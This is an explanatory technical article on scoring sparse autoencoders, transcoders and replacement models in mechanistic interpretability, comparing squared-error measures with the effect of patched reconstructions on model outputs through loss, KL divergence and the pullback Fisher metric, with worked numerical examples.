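# Judging interpretability reconstructions by their effect on model outputs instead of squared error

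## What do sparse dictionaries and replacement models approximate, and how is the error usually scored?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by taking apart the computation inside it. A large language model computes long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader, so researchers usually start by approximating each list with a sum of a few recurring patterns, many of which a person can name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates the numbers at one point in the model, while a transcoder approximates the computation between two points. A replacement model uses transcoders or similar parts in place of some or all of the original layers. None of these is exact, so what they reveal about the original model depends on how much they leave out. Researchers usually measure this error as the squared distance between the original numbers and the approximate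 ones. The main alternative is to measure how much the approximation changes the model's predictions.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, which Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, writes for layer ℓ as

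h(ℓ+½) = h(ℓ) + Attn(h(ℓ))

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ+½) + MLP(h(ℓ+½))

The running sum h is the residual stream. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer for one token, either the residual stream or the output of an attention or MLP component.

After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into next-token probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which are the model output considered here.

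### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and replacement models

Single coordinates of an activation rarely correspond to anything recognisable. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis: the model represents far more concepts than it has coordinates, each as a direction in the space of activations, and gets away with it because only a few concepts are relevant to any one token. An SAE is an attempt to find those directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form for an activation x:

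f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

training loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first line, the encoder, produces a long vector f of feature strengths, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, which has many more entries than x has coordinates. In the loss, the first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes large feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

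Later designs mostly change how the SAE achieves sparsity and keep squared error in the training loss. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest feature strengths and discards the rest. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and discards strengths below it. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of active features per token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a TopK dictionary of 16 million features trained on GPT-4. The training loss for its TopK design is the squared error plus an auxiliary term that revives features that have stopped firing.

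A transcoder has the same two parts but a different target. It takes in the vector that enters an MLP and learns to predict the vector that comes out, so its loss is the squared distance between its prediction and the MLP's true output. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that transcoders are attractive because, once the attention patterns are held fixed, the direct connections between the features of two transcoders are linear, and a researcher can trace how one feature feeds another. An SAE describes what is present at a layer but not how the MLP computes its output. Some transcoders add a "skip" connection, a linear map from input to output that handles the linear part of the MLP's computation. Cross-layer transcoders, as described in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), read the input of one MLP and help to predict the outputs of all the later ones.

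Researchers build a replacement model by swapping each of a model's MLPs for a transcoder. They can then search the replacement for circuits, the chains of features that lead from a prompt to a prediction. A circuit found this way is evidence about the original model only to the extent that the two models compute the same thing.

### Scoring the vector

The reconstruction error is δ = x̂ − x for an SAE; for a transcoder it is the imitation minus the true MLP output. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of ‖δ‖² over many tokens, and some software also divides by the number of coordinates. Raw MSE is hard to compare between layers, since the typical length of an activation can differ by orders of magnitude from one layer to another. Most papers therefore divide by the error of a trivial reconstruction that always returns the average activation μ:

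NMSE = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − μ‖²

R² = 1 − NMSE

NMSE is also called "fraction of variance unexplained", and R² is also called "variance explained". An NMSE of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than always returning the data's average. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out that NMSE can exceed 1 when the squared error is larger than the variance of the data.

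Neuronpedia's page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists the scores of an SAE with 16,384 features on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The SAE explains 75% of the variance with about 80 active features per token. The average activation is 149 units long, the average reconstruction is 138, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.92. These figures imply an error roughly 58 units long, or nearly 40% of the activation's length. The square of that ratio is about 0.15, which is lower than the 0.25 of variance left unexplained because variance excludes the part of an activation that all tokens share. Mendoza-Smith reports the unsquared ratio ‖δ‖/‖x‖, so "relative error" in one paper and "normalised error" in another can be different quantities.

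Dividing by the variance also has a weakness, because a few very large directions can determine the score. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance in the activations. Nearly all of that variance lies along one direction, which the SAEs reproduce almost perfectly. The remaining directions carry the content of the text, according to the paper, and there the SAEs leave 33% of the variance unexplained, about 890 times the share left unexplained overall. An R² close to 1 may therefore mostly reflect how well an SAE reconstructs a single large direction.

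### Running the model on the reconstruction

The alternative is to test the reconstruction inside the model. In the patching test, researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, replace the activation x with its reconstruction x̂, and run the remaining layers as usual. They then compare the predictions with those of the original model.

One comparison uses the model's ordinary training loss, the cross-entropy, which for a single token is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) sets out the standard procedure as three runs over the same text: one with the original activations, one with the reconstructions, and one with the activations set to zero. The score is the share of the damage from zeroing that the reconstruction avoids:

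loss recovered = (L_zero − L_patched) / (L_zero − L_original)

The other comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original distribution p to the patched distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

In an artificial example with a three-word vocabulary, the text so far is "The train leaves at" and the actual next word is "six". Three reconstructions change the model's prediction as follows.

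| | noon | six | dawn | Loss on "six" | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.916 | 0 |
| Reconstruction A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 0.327 |
| Reconstruction B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.916 | 0.139 |
| Reconstruction C | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.050 | 0.006 |

A has the lowest loss of the three, lower even than the original model's, but the worst KL, because it cuts the probability of "noon" to a quarter of its original value and doubles that of "dawn". B swaps the probabilities of the two words that did not come next, which leaves the loss unchanged. C changes the prediction only slightly, but it has the highest loss because the change lowers the probability of the word that came next. A's result is good for someone who wants a better language model, but it is still an error for someone who wants to know what the original model was doing.

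The disagreement shrinks over many tokens. A would have raised the loss by 1.386 if "noon" had come next, but lowered it by 0.693 for "dawn" and by 0.223 for "six". Weighted by the original probabilities, these changes add up to 0.327, which is the KL divergence. So if text followed the model's own probabilities, the average rise in loss would equal the average KL. Real text follows them only approximately, so decreases in loss on some tokens can cancel increases on others. For the Gemma SAE above, Neuronpedia lists an original loss of 2.94, a patched loss of 3.05 and a KL of 0.10. The rise of 0.11 is very close to the KL, but the two can still differ on individual tokens.

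### The trouble with "loss recovered"

The same SAE has a near-perfect loss recovered of 0.99, even though its reconstruction misses a quarter of the variance. The score is this high in large part because of the baseline. Zeroing the residual stream at that layer raises the loss to 12.44, about what a model would get by guessing uniformly among Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 tokens, and nearly any reconstruction looks good compared with that. If the baseline loss were 4.0, the same SAE with the same patched loss would score 0.90.

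Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary for GPT-4 recovers 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing the activations. But when GPT-4 runs on the dictionary's reconstructions, its loss is only as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The score also leaves little room to show improvement. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a dictionary trained on 5 million randomly chosen tokens recovers 0.995 of the loss, and one trained on 500 million recovers 0.997.

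Figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the baseline, layer and text all match. Where the reconstruction is inserted also matters. A single MLP's output is only one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream, so zeroing it generally raises the loss far less than zeroing the whole stream. The raw rise in loss, which McDougall and colleagues report as "delta LM loss", doesn't need a zeroing baseline. KL doesn't need one either, unless it is rescaled against zeroing, as Neuronpedia also does.

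### What recent releases report

Most recent work reports one score of each type. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a typical case. It presents Qwen3-Instruct SAE, which covers three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models. For the two smaller sizes, it includes SAEs at every layer on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output. He and colleagues evaluate the SAEs by L0, variance explained and the change in loss after patching. They note that variance explained does not account for how an error affects later parts of the model.

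Their two fidelity scores, variance explained and loss, don't always improve together. Raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on variance explained but generally improved the loss. In Qwen3-4B, the SAEs on attention outputs explain much of the variance but preserve the model's performance worse than the others. SAEs on the MLP outputs of the middle layers explain notably less variance but preserve performance better. McDougall and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 3, where unexplained variance was roughly the same at all three sites but the increase in loss was consistently larger for the residual stream. These comparisons between sites are only suggestive, because each site has its own variance. Two SAEs with equal R² can therefore have errors of very different lengths, and it would be unsurprising if the longer error did more harm.

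Some work outside language modeling also reports both types of score, but not every release does. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), a study of a transformer that models patients' disease histories, reports unexplained variance and KL after patching. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a large release for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, lists dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and dead features in its account of training, but neither type of score. The team also filtered out activations with extreme norms during training, which would make squared errors harder to compare with those from a release that kept such activations.

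A dictionary can score well on all of these measures and still not be useful. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token, which could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing. They call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient". How fidelity should be defined is a separate question that comes before these.

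Squared error can be computed without running the rest of the model, and it can be a decent guide to the effect on predictions. Gao and colleagues found that MSE and KL follow a clean power law when the number of active features (L0) stays fixed and only the dictionary size varies. But the relation did not hold when they changed the number of active features after training, and at the same MSE their TopK SAEs raised the model's loss less than other designs did.

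Such exceptions are possible because ‖δ‖² depends on the length of the error but not its direction. For example, a change to the final activation that raises all the logits equally leaves every softmax probability the same, while a change of the same length that raises the second-highest logit and lowers the highest can change the model's top prediction. Researchers have responded by building the effect on the output into the distance measure, as the pullback Fisher metric does, or into the training of the dictionary, as end-to-end training does.

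## Do errors of the same size do the same damage to a model's predictions?

Two errors of equal length can have very different effects on a model's predictions. Squared error would still work well as a score if the errors that dictionaries make were about as harmful as other errors of the same length. Researchers test this by fixing the length of an error, varying its direction and measuring how much the model's outputs change, as KL divergence. Most of these tests used GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, whose activations are lists of 768 numbers.

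### SAE errors against random errors

The comparison that started the discussion is by Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*. Gurnee ran GPT-2 small over 2 million tokens of text, using existing SAEs for its residual stream. For each activation x, Gurnee patched in the reconstruction, and then, in a separate run, a random point at the same distance ε from x:

x_random = x + εu

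Here u is a random direction of length 1. The two replacements have exactly the same squared error, so a score based on squared error rates them equally. But the SAE's reconstructions changed the model's predictions more. Depending on the layer, they produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL as the random points and raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much. The whole distribution of KL values was higher for the reconstructions, so a few extreme tokens don't account for the gap.

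Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations. The first was that SAEs trained with a penalty on feature strength tend to produce reconstructions that are too short, and this shrinkage might do the harm. But when Gurnee shortened the original activation to the length of its reconstruction without changing its direction, the KL was almost zero. Stretching the reconstruction back to the original length made the KL slightly worse. The second was that SAE errors at neighbouring tokens point in similar directions and add up, while random errors are independent. To test this, Gurnee changed the activation at only the 32nd token in each of 16,000 texts. The KL fell for every type of change, but the KL from the SAE error was still more than twice the KL from the random error at that token. The same held at the next token in every layer except the last.

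Individual tokens vary a lot around these averages. For some tokens, Gurnee drew 500 random points around the activation at layer 6 and compared the token's reconstruction with them. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as a typical random point, and many others were far worse. The best predictor of a large gap between reconstruction and random points at one layer was a large gap at other layers, so some tokens seem to be hard for SAEs throughout the network. Rare tokens were no more likely to be hard than common ones.

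The gap was smaller for attention outputs. The KL from SAE errors was 0.9 to 1.7 times the KL from random errors of the same size, so in some layers the SAE errors did no extra harm. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap because replacing one component's output changes much less than replacing the whole residual stream. Shrinkage also explained more of the difference here.

Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors and that reducing squared error further might not make them more faithful. One commenter questioned whether an SAE has to preserve the whole output distribution, since some changes in the probabilities of tokens that didn't come next may be noise that doesn't need explaining. Gurnee replied that KL already gives little weight to tokens with a low original probability, and that this was a reason to have a good baseline for how much change to expect from noise.

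### Is random noise a fair baseline?

The first possible explanation Gurnee listed is a flaw in the baseline. The random direction u is isotropic (equally likely to point anywhere), but activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Gurnee's example is a space of 1,000 dimensions in which activations vary along only 500, and the other 500 have little effect on the model. On average, isotropic noise has half its squared length in those other 500 dimensions, which leaves an effective length of about 0.71ε. An SAE's errors should be small in those dimensions, because activations hardly vary there and are easy to reconstruct.

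For small changes, KL grows with the square of the length, so in this example an SAE error would do twice the damage of isotropic noise, even if the error's direction within the 500 useful dimensions were random. By the same arithmetic, the ratio would be 2.2 for a model sensitive to 45% of its dimensions and 4.5 for one sensitive to 22%, or roughly 350 and 170 of GPT-2's 768. This is a crude approximation of a real network, but it shows that a large gap can occur even when nothing is wrong with the SAE.

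Another commenter thought the gap might even be a good sign. On this view, later layers respond to an activation's values along particular feature directions and ignore values below some threshold. A random error is spread over many directions, so it changes each value only slightly. An SAE that has found the right directions but gets the strengths slightly wrong concentrates its error on a few values and pushes them past the threshold. Gurnee replied that if this were true, nearly every reconstruction should be unusually harmful, but many were not.

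Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested the baseline directly, again on GPT-2 small. They measured the mean and covariance of real activations; the covariance records how much activations vary in each direction. They then drew artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, and used the difference between two of them as the direction of the error:

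d = x₁ − x₂, rescaled to the required length

They call this a "cov-random mixture". A "real mixture" is the same, but with two activations taken from unrelated text. Both put most of the noise in directions where activations vary.

Subtracting one unrelated activation from another fixes a less obvious problem too. Earlier experiments had moved x towards some target activation, in the direction x_target − x. That direction contains −x, so a step along it partly erases the activation that was there. Lee and Heimersheim found that such steps changed the output more than mixtures of the same length did, whether the target was real or artificial. A mixture leaves x out. If each activation is a constant b plus a sum of features with directions dᵢ and strengths fᵢ, then

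x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σᵢ ( fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂) ) dᵢ

The constant cancels, leaving a combination of feature directions. This combination is an imperfect stand-in for a natural change because many of its coefficients are negative, and a negative amount of a feature may not correspond to anything in the model.

With these baselines, most of the gap disappeared. The SAE reconstructions still did far more damage than isotropic noise, as Gurnee had found, but their average KL was generally close to that of the two mixtures. At layer 6 it nearly matched the cov-random mixture's, for SAEs with quite different numbers of active features. The match varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't know why. They also compare averages, which would hide the sort of variation between tokens that Gurnee saw.

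Lee and Heimersheim removed the evidence that SAE errors are unusually bad for errors of their type. But they also found that the mixtures did much more damage than isotropic noise of the same length, which is further evidence that length, and therefore squared error, is a poor measure of damage across different types of error.

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) provides similar evidence from changes that only turn or only stretch an activation. In Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, small changes of angle did up to 42.9 times as much damage to the loss as changes of magnitude. This fits Gurnee's finding that rescaling an activation does almost nothing, and it makes sense in models that normalise an activation's length before each component uses it. But changes of magnitude did more damage to accuracy on subject–verb agreement,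 and models with other architectures behaved differently. Which of two errors is worse can therefore depend on which effect on the output is measured.

### How damage grows as an error gets longer

Experiments with longer errors suggest that KL does not always grow with the square of an error's length, so a researcher may not be able to measure each direction's sensitivity once and extrapolate. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) gradually rotated the last token's activation near the start of GPT-2 small towards a random target while keeping its length constant. The KL barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, a flat region they call a plateau, and then rose steeply. When they started from an artificial activation with realistic mean and covariance, the KL began to rise at once.

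Their explanation is based on superposition. A model with more features than dimensions can't make all the feature directions perpendicular, so every active feature makes some others look slightly active too. A network that computes with such features needs a way to suppress these small errors, and that suppression would produce a plateau. Another possibility raised in the report is that GPT-2 simply behaves oddly on activations it never normally produces. The report originally included a second finding, that steps towards another real activation leave the plateau sooner than steps towards an artificial one. Heimersheim later added a note that he was less confident in this finding because of the baseline problems he and Lee had found.

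Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment at the same place in the model, with activations about 56 units long. On average, the final-layer activation changed fastest after a move of about 21 units towards a real activation and 26 towards an artificial one. They also built synthetic activations out of SAE features. Even when they matched how often the features fire and the angles between them, the plateaus around these activations were weaker than those around real ones.

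Giglemiani and colleagues measured distance at the final layer because they didn't trust the shape of KL curves. They found that KL is flat at first and then steep even when the change comes right before the model computes its logits, with no layers left to suppress anything. An artificial example shows why. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.95 and the only other word 0.05, and an error raises the second word's logit by t. Then

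KL = ln(0.95 + 0.05eᵗ) − 0.05t

| Rise in the logit (t) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.10 | 2.75 |

The first unit adds 0.03 to the KL, while the last two add an average of about 0.8 each, even though the logit rises steadily throughout. So a flat start in a KL curve is not by itself evidence of a plateau inside the network.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) give better evidence in *Activation Plateaus*, which used GPT-2 Large and didn't rely on KL. They took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and gradually blended the last token's activation from one to the other. For some pairs the output changed steadily, but for others it stayed close to the first prompt's output, switched abruptly somewhere in the middle, and then stayed close to the second's. With more layers between the change and the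 measurement, the plateaus were flatter and the switch was sharper.

When Shinkle and Heimersheim held the MLP outputs fixed during the blend, the plateaus vanished. Fixing the attention outputs made little difference. They also computed the Jacobian of each MLP, the matrix that describes, to first order, how a small change in its input changes its output. The Jacobians were larger around the switch than on either side of it, and the effect builds up from layer to layer. Two errors in the same direction can therefore look equally harmless by a measure that uses only the sensitivity at the original activation, even though the longer one crosses into a region where the model gives a different answer.

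SAEs trained in different ways end up at different places on these curves. Lee and Heimersheim extended the errors of several SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small up to a length of 101 units, somewhat more than the average distance of 82 between two real activations. For ordinary SAEs, the KL followed the curve for cov-random mixtures fairly closely. For end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to minimise output divergence, the KL stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. These SAEs tend to have large squared errors, so they would look like the worse dictionaries by that measure. Their KL tends to be small, though, because their errors lie mostly in directions that hardly affect the output at the errors' original length.

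The same experiment gave no evidence that end-to-end training finds more influential features. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along the directions of features that were not active in the text. Features from every type of SAE changed the output more than isotropic noise did, and features from sparser SAEs had larger effects. But among SAEs with about 30 active features per token, features from the basic end-to-end design had the smallest effect. They suspect that the directions of these features are spread more evenly through the space, which would make them more like isotropic noise.

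### Newer models

Two 2026 studies looked for plateaus in larger models. *Finding features in transformers* covers Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B. It compares SAE features with "contrastive" directions, such as the difference between a model's average activation on English prompts and on matching Mandarin ones. Turning an activation along a contrastive direction affected the later layers at much smaller angles than turning it along a random one, so direction matters a great deal in these models too. The random directions were differences between real activations, which makes them a stricter baseline than isotropic noise. In most cases, SAE features behaved much like the random directions.

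The follow-up, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), extends the work to six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. It asks whether an error along one feature direction leaves the plateau sooner than an error split between two. To find out, the researchers measured how far they had to push along each of two directions, and along blends of them, before the effect crossed a threshold. They then fitted the curve

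|a|ᵖ + |b|ᵖ = 1

where a and b are the amounts of the two directions, each divided by the amount that reaches the threshold alone. If p = 2, the curve is a circle and blending makes no difference. If p is larger, a blend has to be longer than a pure error to have the same effect.

In Gemma 2 9B, the average p was 2.42 for contrastive directions and 2.28 for the most active SAE features. It was between 2.03 and 2.05 for random directions, differences between random activations and the main directions of variance. Because p compares only pure directions with their blends and leaves out how sensitive the model is to each direction, this result is consistent with the earlier finding that SAE features behave like random directions. The departure from a circle is also modest, since at p = 2.42 an even blend has to be about 6% longer than a pure error to do the same damage. Still, any measure that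 is quadratic in the error implies p = 2, so it would miss this effect even if it weighted every direction correctly.

Neither study tests the reconstruction errors of SAEs. No one seems to have published a repeat of Gurnee's comparison on a model released in 2025 or 2026, and most of the evidence from errors of matched length still comes from GPT-2 small. The later work makes it likely that the direction of an error also matters in larger models, but the ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 come from one small model and one family of SAEs.

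### The parts of an error that are easy and hard to predict

For SAE errors themselves, the best evidence from larger models comes from Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. "Dark matter" is their name for the variance that SAEs leave unexplained. They studied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and began by asking how much of the error can be predicted from the activation. For each SAE they fitted a matrix B so that Bx comes as close as possible to the missing part of the activation, x − x̂:

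linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − Bx

The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, whereas an SAE that had simply missed some features at random might be expected to leave an unpredictable error. A linear function of x predicted the squared length of the error even better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. Larger and smaller SAEs also mostly had high error on the same tokens. The linear part's cosine similarity with the activation was only about 0.5, so it isn't just a correction for reconstructions that are too short.

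Engels and colleagues think the linear part of the error contains features the dictionary hasn't learned yet, and that the nonlinear part contains fewer of them. In the middle layers, wider dictionaries with the same sparsity had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. A better method of choosing the feature strengths for each activation cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. When they trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part reconstructed its target less well and found features that were slightly harder to interpret.

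Engels and colleagues tested how much the nonlinear error affects the model's predictions. They ran Gemma 2 9B on SAE reconstructions from layer 20, added back either the linear or the nonlinear error, and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have restored slightly more than its share. The nonlinear error therefore harms the model's predictions, and a wider dictionary of the same design would probably leave much of that damage in place.

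This is also the strongest result here in favour of squared error, because two quite different parts of the same error did about as much damage as their sizes suggested. It is compatible with the GPT-2 experiments, where the large discrepancies came from comparing SAE errors with isotropic noise, and errors with more similar origins did more similar damage. But Engels and colleagues averaged the loss over many tokens, so their test provides little evidence about individual predictions. Size was also a fair guide in a smaller test. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) removes single SAE features from Pythia-410M and finds a rank correlation of 0.896 between a feature's activation magnitude and the resulting KL divergence. The correlation is higher, at 0.997, for the Fisher cost, which weights the change by the output's local sensitivity.

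### When R² and loss disagree about which SAE is better

Researchers choosing between dictionaries usually look at normalised scores such as R², which add another source of disagreement. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log self-published under the name mongoobi, reports results for TopK SAEs with eight active features per token, trained on the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M using 10 million tokens for each. The larger model's SAE had a higher R² than the smaller model's (0.961 against 0.807), but patching in its reconstructions raised the loss more (76.5% against 66%).

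The sizes of the errors and the variance of the activations are enough to explain this reversal, without considering the direction of the errors. The larger model's SAE had a squared error of about 161 per token, against 44 for the other SAE, but its R² was higher because the larger model's activations had 18 times the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also describes this weakness of variance explained. The two SAEs rank in the same order by relative error, ‖δ‖/‖x‖, as they do by loss. The evidence for the difference in loss was also weak, because the two SAEs' confidence intervals overlapped.

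More training removed the reversal. *Transport Geometry as a Testable Hypothesis* (mongoobi, 2026) reports the differences between the two SAEs after longer training, calculated as larger model minus smaller. The loss score is 2 minus the ratio of the patched loss to the original loss, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the loss has doubled.

| Training tokens | Runs | Difference in R² | Difference in loss score |
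|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4 | +0.150 | −0.099 |
| 50 million | 1 | +0.108 | +0.018 |
| 100 million | 3 | +0.096 | +0.009 |

By 50 million tokens both scores favoured the larger model's SAE, so the original result was at least partly due to undertraining, as the first post had suggested it might be. At 100 million tokens the difference in R² was still about ten times the difference in the loss score, which mongoobi takes as a sign of a remaining distortion. That argument is weak because the two scores have different scales, and there is no reason to expect their differences to match. The figures do support the claim that a sizeable advantage in R² came with almost no advantage in loss.

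A comparison within one model avoids some of these problems. For the smaller model, going from 10 million to 50 million training tokens raised R² only from 0.807 to 0.863, but it cut the rise in loss from 66% to 33%. R² alone therefore understates how much the extra training helped. These are still small experiments by a single author, with few repeated runs.

*ScopeSAE* (2026), which compares several SAE designs at 64 active features, reports a more recent reversal that doesn't involve two model sizes. RouteSAE has a higher normalised error than a TopK SAE (0.17 against 0.13) but a lower KL (83 against 109 in the paper's units). RouteSAE combines information from several layers, so its lower KL may come partly from where the errors enter the model and not only from their direction.

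## How can distance between activations be defined by its effect on the output?

The pullback Fisher metric weights each direction of an error by how much a small step along it changes the model's next-token predictions. The weights follow from the model's parameters, so researchers don't have to fit them to data. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) call training SAEs with squared error an "objective-metric mismatch", but their study of 844 SAEs for Gemma 2 uses only Euclidean distances, so it doesn't estimate how much the mismatch matters.

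### Deriving the metric

Let h be the activation of one token at some layer. The remaining layers turn it into a final activation h_L = f(h), the output of the last normalisation step. The unembedding matrix has one row w_v for every token v in the vocabulary, and the logit of v is the dot product w_v·h_L. An error δ in h changes the final activation by some amount Δ, which changes the prediction.

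The Jacobian J describes how δ becomes Δ. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of h_L changes when coordinate j of h changes. For a small error,

Δ ≈ Jδ

To get from Δ to the prediction, write the softmax as a log-probability:

ln p(v) = w_v·h_L − A(h_L), where A(h_L) = ln Σᵤ exp(w_u·h_L)

If q is the distribution after the change, substituting both log-probabilities into the formula for KL gives

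KL(p‖q) = A(h_L + Δ) − A(h_L) − w̄·Δ

Here w̄ = Σᵥ p(v)w_v is the average unembedding row, weighted by the current probabilities. It is also the slope of A, so w̄·Δ is the rise in A that a straight-line extrapolation would predict. KL is the actual rise minus that prediction. This formula is exact, and Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) use it in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* to argue that the final layer has a natural geometry that isn't flat.

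The first-order term therefore cancels. This also follows directly from KL having its minimum at Δ = 0, because a smooth function is flat at its minimum. As a result, the KL from a small error grows with the square of the error's length.

What remains, to second order, is the curvature of A. Differentiating w̄ once more gives

H = Σᵥ p(v)(w_v − w̄)(w_v − w̄)ᵀ

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ

The formula shows that H, the output Fisher matrix, is the covariance of the unembedding rows under the current prediction. The error Δ changes the logit of token v by w_v·Δ, and ΔᵀHΔ is the variance of these changes when each token is weighted by its probability. This variance is zero if the error raises every logit by the same amount, and close to zero if it changes only the logit of a very unlikely token.

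Replacing Δ with Jδ carries the formula back to the earlier layer:

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½(Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) = ½δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

G is the pullback Fisher metric, and ½δᵀGδ is the Fisher cost of the error. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *FishBack* that what the formula leaves out shrinks with the cube of the error's length. The layers between h and h_L are far from linear, but only their first derivatives appear in the formula because their curvature is multiplied by the slope of KL at Δ = 0, which is zero. Optimisation researchers call G the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, and their methods for working with it without writing it out are useful here too.

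### An example with two tokens

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the model chooses between two tokens, whose logits differ by 3h₁ + 0.1h₂. At h = 0 each token has a probability of 0.5. With only two tokens, the variance of the logit changes is p(1 − p) times the squared change in the gap, so

½δᵀGδ = ½ × 0.25 × (3δ₁ + 0.1δ₂)²

| Error δ | Squared error | Fisher cost | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
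| (0.2, 0) | 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.0443 |
| (0, 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| (0.1, −3) | 9.01 | 0 | 0 |

The errors (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) have the same squared error, but the first produces 900 times the squared change in the gap. The error (0.1, −3) has about 225 times the squared error of either, but it leaves the output unchanged because its two components' effects on the gap (+0.3 and −0.3) cancel.

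G is not strictly a metric, because it gives some errors zero length. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) handles this by requiring a positive length only in the directions along which activations vary. A given model and its data may not meet this condition.

G also depends on the activation. At h = (1, 0) the gap is 3, so the model gives one token a probability of 0.95. The error (0.2, 0) still moves the gap by 0.6, but its Fisher cost is now 0.008, less than a fifth of what it was. The metric therefore measures small steps away from one particular activation. For two points further apart, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, add up the lengths of many small steps along the straight line between them:

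distance = ∫₀¹ √( δᵀ G(h + tδ) δ ) dt

This is the length of one particular route, and a curved route might be shorter.

### Why behaviour can't justify squared error

The main argument for G is that a model's behaviour doesn't depend on the coordinates used to write down its activations, whereas squared error does. Suppose an engineer replaces every activation h at one layer with Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and makes the rest of the model multiply by A⁻¹ before doing anything else. The new model makes exactly the same predictions. An error δ becomes Aδ, and the Jacobian becomes JA⁻¹. It follows that

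new G = (JA⁻¹)ᵀH(JA⁻¹) = A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹

new Fisher cost = ½(Aδ)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹)(Aδ) = ½δᵀGδ

new squared error = (Aδ)ᵀ(Aδ) = δᵀAᵀAδ

The Fisher cost stays the same for every A, but the squared error stays the same for every δ only if A is a rotation or reflection. In the two-token example, the engineer could multiply h₂ by 30 and divide its weight in the gap by 30. The error (0, 0.2) then becomes (0, 6), with a squared error of 36, while (0.2, 0) still has a squared error of 0.04. The two squared errors used to be equal, but now the error that does less damage has a squared error 900 times larger. With a suitable A, the engineer can make squared error rank any two errors either way, unless they lie along the same line.

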